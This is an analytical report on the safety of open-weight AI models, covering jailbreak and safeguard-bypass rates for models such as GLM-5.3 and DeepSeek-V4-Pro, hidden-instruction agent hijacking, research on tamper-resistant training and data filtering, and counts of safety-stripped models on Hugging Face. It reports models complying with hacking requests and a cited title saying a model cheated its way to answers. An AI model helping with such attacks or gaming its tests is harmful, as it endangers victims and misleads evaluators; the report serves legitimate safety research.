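Testers found few refusals to remove in some of the largest models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a series of hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Such refusals make the two models' abilities harder to compare, because a refused task leaves no answer to grade.

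The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed capability and safeguards separately in its report on GLM-5.2. It found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

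Z.ai expected its next model, GLM-5.3, to be more dangerous, and on 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The extra work seems to have achieved little. In tests that Anthropic published on 29 September, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated attacks (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

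That is a compliance result. For capability, Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had given only to selected security teams because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the figures:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
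| Full takeover of a program's execution, across 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The success rates in the first row are 12.2 and 13.7 per cent. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The second test doesn't distinguish the two models any better, but GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on it, so GLM-5.3 can do something GLM-5.2 couldn't.

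Anthropic also had a researcher use GLM-5.3 for a day to look for flaws in a copy of a popular browser. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is the closest any of these tests came to a real attack, although a professional directed the model and the target was a test copy.

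Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. That is more than the 2023 figure of $200, but a small criminal group could still afford it. An attacker for whom the simple techniques are enough doesn't need to spend that money.

The security company Irregular tested the unmodified version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai had released. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

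Irregular also found that memorisation can make some capability scores less reliable. In separate tests, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in public code. Memorised code contributed to the result in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Anthropic's test on known Chrome flaws could have the same weakness, because the code is public. This is less of a concern for the browser session, because nobody had previously reported the flaws found there.

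These results also show that the safety gap alone doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. If a model already helps with every hacking task, removing its safeguards changes nothing, so its safety gap for hacking is zero, however dangerous it is. A small Llama model that refuses nearly everything can have a much larger gap and be far less useful to a criminal.

Even when a large model refuses harmful requests, an attacker may not have to change the weights to get past its safeguards. *Security Stress Test* describes how FAR.AI researchers bypassed the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's hosted service. One publicly known jailbreak worked every time, and the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. DeepSeek could have noticed the attack on its hosted service, but the model can also be downloaded and attacked where DeepSeek can't see it.

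### Who ran the tests

| Tester | Compliance | Capability | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Before and after removal | Multiple-choice knowledge | FAR.AI promotes stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI | Trained refusals away first | Biology and hacking tests | Wanted to release the model |
| Hossain and colleagues | Combined with answer quality | General exam, to exclude damaged models | Offer their toolkit as a standard |
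| SaferAI | Counted refusals | Hacking and biology tasks | Campaigns for AI safety |
| Anthropic | Rate of successful bypasses | Working exploits | Competes with Z.ai |
| CAISI | Assessed safeguards | Hacking and general tests | Part of a government competing with China |
| Irregular | Counted refusals | Simulated attacks | Sells security testing |

The studies are less independent than their number suggests. FAR.AI took part in the safety gap study, the 21-model comparison and the DeepSeek test, and the first two use the same automatic grader for harmful answers. If that grader scores answers too high, both sets of results are inflated. But FAR.AI and its partners have published their code, so other researchers can check the results.

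Anthropic has the most obvious commercial interest. It sells a competing product, and it restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that such hacking abilities were dangerous, so evidence that a rival gave away a model with similar abilities supports its position. But others broadly agree with Anthropic about the model's capability. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Irregular reached the same view in October.

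CAISI seems to have looked for strengths as well as faults in Chinese models. According to its report on GLM-5.2, the model resisted every publicly available "agent hijacking" attack that CAISI tried. These attacks use instructions hidden in a document or web page to take control of an AI system.

Anthropic's claim that the same attacks failed against Claude has much less outside support. The company knows its own defences and chose the attacks. Claude also normally runs behind filters that a downloaded GLM-5.3 lacks. The comparison fairly describes what an attacker faces in each case, but it can't show how well Claude's refusals would withstand attack if somebody had its weights.

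## Experiments on safeguards meant to survive modification

People can easily remove a model's refusals, so researchers have tried two ways of building protection that lasts. Tamper-resistant training is extra training intended to make a model's safeguards hard to remove. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training text.

Researchers test these safeguards in much the same way. They play the attacker, fine-tune the protected model on harmful material, and stop at intervals to measure how harmful and how capable it has become. They do the same to an unprotected model for comparison. They report the length of the attack in steps or tokens. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples, and tokens are the fragments of text the model reads.

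### Training models to resist tampering

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences by which of these they try to prevent. Anchoring defences try to keep the model from becoming harmful. Several of them simulate a short attack during safety training and adjust the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. Self-destruction defences let the model become harmful but try to ruin its general ability as it does. One method arranges the weights so that any change that improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse.

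In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, then at MIT, said that the best defences added after a model's main training could withstand only "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues put the limit at several hundred steps when people other than a defence's inventors test it. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Some of that gap arises because a step usually covers several examples. But Zloczower and colleagues also cite an outside re-test of two well-known defences in which small changes, such as a different random seed or different training data, overturned the inventors' conclusions.

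Zloczower and colleagues then tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied each of six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for up to 3,375 steps, at three intensities. In all 72 of these runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a Llama 3.1 model at the highest intensity, the six protected versions finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected version finished at 0.528.

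One defence held on one model, Zephyr, which has 7 billion weights, and kept its harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the protected Zephyr scored only 43 per cent on general tests before any attack, against 66 per cent for the unprotected version, so few people would choose to use it. On a Qwen model, the same defence let harmfulness climb to 0.36, after which it fell to 0.24 as general ability collapsed. This is a partial success because the attacker ends up with a broken model, but an attacker who saved copies along the way could still use the best one.

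*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, reports a more promising result. It describes PATCHER, a defence that simulates much longer attacks than earlier defences did. PATCHER runs an attack for several hundred steps, records the total change to the weights, and trains the model to keep refusing even with that change added. Reusing one recorded change for many rounds of defence keeps the computation to roughly twice that of ordinary safety training.

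The researchers tested PATCHER on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, which they attacked for 2,000 steps. The model's ability to learn mathematics from further training was unharmed. The protection depended heavily on where the attacker's data came from:

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Harmful answers with ordinary safety training | Harmful answers with PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the simulated attacks | 56% | 18% |
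| A second collection | 70% | 37% |
| A third collection | 76% | 71% |

The attack on PATCHER ran for 2,000 steps, far more than Casper's couple of hundred, but it was mild. In the standard version, only a fifth of the training examples were harmful, and the rest were mathematics problems. Counting repeats, the model was trained on about 1,600 harmful examples, compared with 27,000 for the models in the 72 runs. PATCHER also weakened as the attacker's collection of examples grew. Until outsiders test it with a larger and less familiar collection, Casper's summary remains a fair description of defences added after a model's main training. The 72 runs can't confirm his figure exactly, because they weren't designed to find the shortest attack that works.

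Longer simulated attacks may also not be enough. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences against fine-tuning could fail against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, mathematically analysed a broad class of defences, including their own, that slow down harmful training. They showed that an attacker who knows enough can restore the normal speed, but that doing so requires a proportionate increase in the size of the model.

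### Leaving knowledge out

Tamper-resistant training mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the leading experiment on keeping that knowledge out from the start. It was a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then identified harmless ones to keep. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training text. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

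The researchers measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test of biology facts that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on this test, while random guessing should score 25 per cent. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they lost nothing measurable on unrelated subjects.

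The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning that material for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the added defences. Casper quotes the tenfold figure in the talk. The UK AI Security Institute also quotes it, as do Bengio and colleagues, who call filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. All of them take the figure from this one study, which Casper co-led.

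Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by giving the models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. A defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, stopped them from using the passages. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

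How much this matters in practice is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the right passage could read it without the model's help. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that human experts get more out of a search engine than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks knowledge of the subject would still perform worse, even with documents to search, than one that has it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

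O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the models harder to correct by teaching them false biology. This didn't work, and it often raised the models' scores on the test.

### Later tests of filtering

Removing a whole document from the training data because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest of the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that removing individual tokens instead gave a better tradeoff between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping other abilities. The effect was greater in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses or from a few that a user supplies.

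Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1 billion weights. They removed medical documents from the training text, but every fifty steps they used some of the removed documents for one training step in reverse, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

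| Protection on the largest model | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

On the largest model, suppression made the attack take about twenty times as long as filtering alone did, compared with three times on the smallest. Suppression barely worsened the largest model's general predictions, but it reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, somewhat more than filtering alone did.

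In absolute terms, though, 2.09 million tokens is about a ten-thousandth of what the model was trained on, and far less than the 305 million tokens used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. The two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi count an attack as successful when the model predicts medical text well, and a model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of the facts. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still scored lower than the filtered one at the end of their longest attack.

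A related approach tries to confine the unwanted knowledge to a few of the model's weights, which the developer deletes before release. The developer could keep the complete version for trusted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this on models with 64 million and 254 million weights, using Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles as the knowledge to remove. Models that small know too little to be tested on weapons knowledge. The researchers expect that this method, too, would fail if someone supplied the model with the missing information.

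The least encouraging result concerns protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. Developers of biological models have made filtering training data their main safeguard. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed as good at everything else. Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored nearly all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one data-centre chip, or about $80, though the cost rose with model size.

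### Which harms each approach suits

Filtering training data works on knowledge, but much less well on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific facts are precise and appear in relatively few documents, most of which a developer can remove. A model needs no particular facts to be abusive or willing to help a criminal. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, possibly because a model has to be able to recognise abuse to avoid it.

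Biological and chemical weapons are the best candidates for filtering out of training data, though doing so is still difficult. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole fields of science seems to have a more lasting effect than removing a narrow topic, and that the filter OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much they removed, so it is hard to know why one filter works and another doesn't.

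Hacking is much harder to leave out of training data, because repairing software requires finding its flaws, and programming is one of the main things customers want from a model. A developer can remove instructions for attacks, but a model that programs well may work out much of the rest. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Moonshot decided to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro despite this difficulty. For fraud, there is hardly anything to filter, because a model that can write a convincing email can write a fraudulent one.

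Tamper-resistant training could in principle cover all of these, since it protects the model's refusal rather than the knowledge behind it. Of the two approaches, it is therefore the only one that offers much against fraud or harassment, but attackers also undo it more easily. Images of child sexual abuse are a separate case. Bengio and colleagues want developers to share filters for such material, because no developer benefits from training on it, but they also want image models to have safeguards that survive later modification.

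### Cost and guarantees

A developer has to settle on a defence before releasing the model. The attacker then studies the model and decides what to try and for how long. Zloczower and colleagues point out that training against longer simulated attacks doesn't solve this, because the attacker can always train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues accept that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, and that other attacks would probably be more effective.

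A safeguard can pass every test its developer runs and still be likely to fail against an attacker. Suppose a developer tries 50 different attacks and all of them fail. If 5.8 per cent of all possible attacks worked, all 50 would still fail about one time in twenty (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who then tried 50 others would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works. This assumes that both sides pick attacks at random. A real attacker would choose them with the defence in mind, and nobody would see the failed attempts.

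In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. They describe making models harder to misuse as the first line of defence and think it is far too early to dismiss these methods. The UK AI Security Institute similarly says that no current method offers a hard guarantee, but that several together can meaningfully reduce the risk. It ranks filtering training data among the two most important methods. Even a breakable safeguard can reduce misuse, because many people who would misuse a model if it took one download will not learn to fine-tune one.

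Most of the cost of undoing a safeguard may be in data rather than computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more for very little, but they expect the data to be the real obstacle. The harmless biology collection they used belongs to a larger set of collections and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. From this they infer that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars, and they think truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble because it takes rare expertise. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether the need for data is much of a barrier.

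Making a safeguard expensive to undo helps less when people share modified models, because even if the expense stops 99 people in 100, the last one can upload a modified copy. This is a serious problem for refusals, since hobbyists remove them for fun and publish the modified models under their own names. It may be less serious when a safeguard works by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. A hobbyist has little reason to spend tens of thousands of dollars teaching a model about pathogens, and a group that did so to build a weapon would have good reason to keep the model to itself.

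## Counts of modified models on public repositories

People who remove a model's refusals often publish the result under a searchable label, so researchers can find it too. Three studies have run such searches on a large scale, all on Hugging Face. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold files, a description and a download counter). *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 models. 10a Labs found 3,471 original safety-stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

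### How the researchers searched

Sokhansanj used the simplest method, a program that searched repository names, tags and descriptions for 18 keywords. It discarded models that don't generate text and kept doubtful cases. By the cutoff of 9 September 2025, it had found repositories from 1,303 accounts. The keywords included "uncensored" and "abliterated", but also "unlock" and "roleplay". A model built for role-play may still refuse everything the original model refuses. Sokhansanj tested only 20 of the models, so the share of false matches is unknown.

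Keyword searches also miss models whose pages contain little information, so Lin and colleagues looked at what each model was made from. They collected 17,104 models by searching for 15 terms and 41 well-known model names, and by adding models from a directory and from applications. Then they built a network that linked each model to its parent models and its training data. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safeguarded, and trained a classifier to label the rest using their own descriptions and those of their neighbours in the network. For example, one model's page had no information about safeguards but listed a collection of harmful answers as training data, which indicated that the model was uncensored.

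On the labelled models, the classifier was right about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for an AI model that read the descriptions and 74 per cent for keyword matching. The labelled models were probably easier than average to classify, because the researchers had picked ones whose status was clear from their pages. Keyword matching alone is therefore probably even less reliable on typical models.

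10a Labs searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything published by 15 known prolific producers, which gave 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted these into originals, repackaged copies, merges, harmful datasets and false matches. It rejected 5,367 candidates, or 30 per cent. The remaining 12,360 repositories included 547 merges and 178 datasets, and the rest were originals and repackaged copies.

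### Why the totals differ

| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Up to 9 September 2025 | March 2022 to 1 July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Method | Keywords | Keywords, then links between models | Keywords, then GPT-5 |
| Total | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Compressed or repackaged copies | Not separated | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Counts models that never had safeguards | Not intentionally | Yes | No |

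Most of the models in these totals are copies. About three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found are compressed versions of other models, which leaves 2,951 that are not. The originals and merges in the 10a Labs count come to 4,018. By either count, people had made a few thousand modified models, and the rest were conversions of these to other formats and precisions. Even the smaller figures are counts of repositories, so weights that a producer uploads twice are counted twice.

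The studies also define their subject differently. Lin and colleagues include any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had any. Their most downloaded model is the first one Mistral AI released, a raw model with no built-in moderation. In their abstract, they present that model's more than 19 million downloads as a sign of how widely people use uncensored models. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are ordinary releases by Mistral AI or EleutherAI, from which nobody had removed any safeguards. These seven account for about 73 million downloads, or 40 per cent of the total for all 11,598 models.

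The counts also depend on the dates they cover. Sokhansanj stopped collecting data before an automated removal tool appeared in late 2025, as did Lin and colleagues, and 10a Labs left out everything published before 2024.

### Whether "uncensored" models comply

A model's label is only its uploader's claim, so Sokhansanj checked by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. 10a Labs quotes 74.1 per cent for the modified models, from an earlier draft. GPT-5 classified the answers, and its classifications of compliance matched Sokhansanj's own for 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300.

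Partial answers counted as compliance, and some of the requests were unsafe only in a legal sense, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which Chinese rules forbid. Average compliance with requests for plainly harmful instructions rose from almost zero in the unmodified models to more than 75 per cent in the modified ones. Compliance rose least for requests for biased or discriminatory text.

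The average for the unmodified models depends heavily on one DeepSeek model, which complied with 39 per cent of requests as released. The other four average about 14 per cent. Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models from each family when choosing the 20 modified models, so they aren't a random sample. The smallest one tested has 14 billion weights, whereas the most common size in the collection is about 8 billion. Size made no consistent difference among the models tested, but this may not hold for smaller ones.

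Lin and colleagues ran a similar check with 55 harmful requests. The models they had classified as uncensored answered 69 per cent without using a known refusal phrase, compared with 23 per cent for the safeguarded ones. They also report checking 84 of the uncensored models and confirming every one. They drew 48 of these at random, 12 for each method of making such models. The other 36 were models from which those 48 derived, though they describe all 84 as randomly sampled. Zero mistakes in a simple random sample of 48 would be consistent with an error rate of 6 per cent, or about 700 of the 11,598.

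Both tests suggest that the labels are broadly right. They also show that many models labelled uncensored still refuse a fair number of requests, so a count of labelled models overstates the number that will answer every request.

### Many producers, few repackagers

10a Labs distinguishes producers, who remove the safeguards, from repackagers, who convert the resulting models for other hardware. It found at least 1,055 producer accounts and 1,011 repackager accounts. Only 24 per cent of the producers also repackage.

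About 61 per cent of producers published a single model, while the 22 most active made 31 per cent of all originals, or roughly 49 each. The search method may exaggerate this imbalance, because 10a Labs collected the complete output of 15 prolific producers but relied on keywords to find everyone else's.

Repackaging is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies, and the largest made 2,905, or 36 per cent, with a partly automated process. The other thousand or so repackagers made about four copies each. The third-largest account describes itself as part of the largest one's team, so two groups may have made about half of all the copies.

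Sokhansanj had found the same account at the top six months earlier, with 18.5 per cent of repositories and 21.5 per cent of downloads. Five accounts received 60.6 per cent of all downloads and twenty received 85.8 per cent. The paper's abstract attributes the 60 per cent to the top 5 per cent of accounts, which would be 65 accounts instead of five. 10a Labs repeats this mistake and also wrongly gives the figure as a share of models instead of downloads.

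Originals averaged 2.4 copies each, but the distribution was very uneven. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. That producer made less than 6 per cent of the originals but accounted for 22 per cent of the copies. Everyone else's originals averaged 1.9 copies. The Mistral-based model that a commercial service commissioned had 73 copies, so many other models must have had one or none.

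A copy keeps a model available if the original disappears. A popular model may exist in dozens of places, while an obscure one may vanish when its maker closes the account, so the average number of copies is a poor guide to how durable a particular model is.

### Growth after automation

Producers published about 89 originals a month between January 2024 and October 2025, and about 338 a month over the following four and a half months. 10a Labs attributes the increase to the automated tool. No models made with it appeared in October 2025, but 132 appeared in November, making up 55.5 per cent of that month's originals.

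The timing makes the explanation convincing, but the tool doesn't account for the whole increase. In early 2026 it produced 54 per cent of new originals. If that share held for the whole period, other methods produced about 155 a month, three quarters more than the earlier monthly total for all methods. Interest in modified models may have been growing anyway, and developers had released more models to modify.

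The comparison also makes the jump look larger than it was. An average over 22 months hides any growth during those months, and November's total works out to only about 238. 10a Labs dated models by when people published them, so its counts omit models deleted before the search, and older models had more time to be deleted. Models made with the tool are also easier to find because its name has become a common tag. These effects would have to be very large to explain a nearly fourfold rise.

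The tool brought in new people as well as more models, and the number of producers grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. The tool's users made 4.6 models each on average, while people who fine-tuned refusals away made 2.1. About half of the tool's users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who fine-tuned.

Earlier figures show that a short trend can be a poor guide. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models, including copies, in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj then saw growth slowing in mid-2025 and suggested this was because developers were releasing fewer notable models to modify. However, the number of originals surged within months.

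Repackaging didn't grow as fast as the number of originals. 10a Labs reports that total uploads peaked at 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026. Subtracting 338 originals leaves 1.6 to 2.2 copies or merges per original, slightly below the average for the whole period. The ratio may still rise, since the newest models had been online for only a few weeks.

### Where the original models came from

10a Labs traced 57 per cent of modified models to Western developers and 38 per cent to Chinese ones. Its figures for individual model families imply roughly these shares of the total:

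| Original developer | Country | Share of modified models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 30% |
| Meta (Llama) | United States | 30% |
| Google (Gemma) | United States | 10% |
| Mistral AI | France | 9% |
| Other Western developers | Various | 9% |
| Other Chinese developers | China | 8% |
| Developers elsewhere | For example South Korea | 1% |
| Unidentified | Unknown | 4% |

Chinese models were the source of 1 per cent of new uploads in the first quarter of 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since been between 43 and 51 per cent. 10a Labs thinks producers simply use what is popular and available. The producer whose models attract the most copies takes 61 per cent of its source models from Chinese developers, but two other leading producers take 83 and 69 per cent from Western ones.

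These shares don't show whose safeguards are weakest. Sokhansanj noticed that the share of modified models based on Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent, and suggested that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove. People might equally have lost interest in Phi. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to attack several models in the same way.

### How far the automatic sorting can be trusted

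10a Labs ran GPT-5 over the candidates once, without human review, and didn't measure its error rate. Errors matter most in the split between originals and copies, because the average of 2.4 copies per original depends on it. If 5 per cent of the repositories classed as copies were really originals, there would be 3,879 originals and 7,756 copies, and the average would fall to 2.0. If instead 5 per cent of the originals were really copies, the average would rise to 2.5.

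Classification errors could also change the total, since wrong acceptances and wrong rejections may not cancel out. The total would fall by more than 1,200 if a tenth of the accepted repositories don't belong in it, and rise by more than 500 if a tenth of those GPT-5 rejected do.

Lin and colleagues provide the best available hint about accuracy: their AI model classified 85 per cent of models correctly from their descriptions. That figure can't be applied directly to GPT-5, because their model was older and weaker and only classified whether a model was uncensored. GPT-5's near-perfect record in Sokhansanj's study is even less relevant, because there it was used to assess answers to harmful requests. 10a Labs could have estimated accuracy directly by checking a few hundred repositories by hand.

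Some findings would hold even with a fair amount of error. The largest repackagers are easy to recognise, so their dominance is probably real. Misclassification also can't easily explain the monthly rise, unless GPT-5 made far more mistakes about old models than new ones. Finer details are less certain. 10a Labs says safety-stripped models make up 6 per cent of the third-largest repackager's output, but 364 copies out of more than 26,000 models is 1.4 per cent.

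### Why downloads are not users

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the modified models, not counting 837 that had no download figure. One ordinary Qwen model with about 7 billion weights had 38.4 million downloads.

Neither number can be converted into a count of people. Hugging Face's public counter adds up a repository's downloads without showing how many users made them. One user whose rented computer starts afresh and downloads the model every night adds 365 downloads a year. A company that downloads the model once and offers it to 10,000 customers adds one, and someone who gets the files from a friend adds none.

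Better download records exist, but outsiders can't normally see them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face's complete download history, uses internal data with repeated downloads removed and describes the public figures as less precise.

Downloads are also an uncertain guide to which versions people prefer. Sokhansanj reported that quantized (compressed) models made up nearly half of the repositories but received only 10.1 per cent of downloads, and concluded that people mostly wanted full-precision models. That share is about 4.4 million downloads, but the largest repackager, whose business is compressing models, had more than 9.2 million. The most likely explanation is that the study counted any repository without a precision label as full precision. Many compressed models would then be in the wrong group, and people may not prefer full precision after all.

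### What a search of one hub misses

The largest group missing from these counts is probably modified models that people never upload. A keyword search may also miss a modified model uploaded under an innocent name, though the network method might find it if its page lists the parent model.

Other hubs hold some of the missing models. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five other hubs and found 3,826 of them (33 per cent) on at least one. Most were on OpenCSG (2,473) or ModelScope (1,670). They searched for the same account and model names, so they would have missed renamed copies and anything never on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj treated the other hubs as minor and pointed out that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, but regulation had apparently not kept these 1,670 models off.

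People also share files directly. In December 2026 PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for machine-learning programmers, described a members-only file-sharing site set up to preserve open-weight models that might disappear. The site's catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of them abliterated models. It was far smaller than Hugging Face, where all the original repositories were still online. But searches of hubs can't measure this kind of sharing, and outsiders wouldn't see a private group that had no public catalogue.

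Sokhansanj also left out image generators, as did Lin and colleagues. Image generators are generally smaller than language models and easier to modify at home, and they are the models most closely tied to synthetic child sexual abuse material. A low count of modified language models therefore doesn't show that this kind of misuse is rare.

### Totals in late 2026

Since 10a Labs finished collecting data, several people have published simpler counts of the Hugging Face models that carry a particular label. Orr (2026) gave one for the security company Alice in *One Pass to Break Them All*. *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026), a guide by a French web consultant, gives the most recent. The May figure comes from NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

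| Date in 2026 | Models | Label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | More than 4,800 | "Abliterated" | Orr |
| May | More than 6,000 | "Abliterated" | NPR |
| July | More than 6,500 | "Abliterated", "uncensored" or the removal tool's name | Stokel-Walker |
| 23 September | 8,159 | "Abliterated" | Guézennec |

NPR put the number at only about 600 in 2024. The later counts are less consistent than they look. Stokel-Walker's July figure covers three labels, so it should be well above the May figure, which covers one. One search may have counted only formal tags and another any mention in a model's name. None of the four counts separates originals from copies.

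The number of repositories labelled "abliterated" rose by about 3,400 between March and September, or 560 a month. In March, that number was roughly 39 per cent of the total 10a Labs found. If the ratio stayed the same, the total would have reached about 21,000 by late September. That is probably too high, because abliteration has become more popular than other methods. Adding only the newly labelled models to the 10a Labs total gives about 15,700. Both estimates assume that the labels meant the same thing throughout and that few models disappeared.

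Either figure is a small share of the models on Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026, so the 12,182 modified models and copies that 10a Labs had found by early March were just under half of one per cent of the total.

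## Evidence of how modified models are used

A modified model does no harm until someone uses it, and some evidence of use is much closer to harm than the rest. Published program code shows what someone built, though perhaps nobody ever ran it. A paid service or an advertisement on a criminal forum shows that someone expects customers. Abuse images and break-ins are themselves harms. Researchers have counted the published code in some detail, but even the victim of a break-in may not know which model the attacker used.

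### Applications built on safety-stripped models

Besides counting safety-stripped models on Hugging Face, 10a Labs searched GitHub for applications that use them. It searched for model names, phrases describing applications and topic tags, and collected 44,705 candidates. Sorting reduced these to 1,643 applications that use a safety-stripped model, recommend one or choose one by default.

| Function | Share of the 1,643 applications |
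|---|---|
| General chatbots | 37% |
| Cybersecurity tools | 16% |
| Document processing | 16% |
| Sexual role-play and storytelling | 6% |
| Dedicated malware generators | Under 1% |
| Coding tools and everything else | About 25% |

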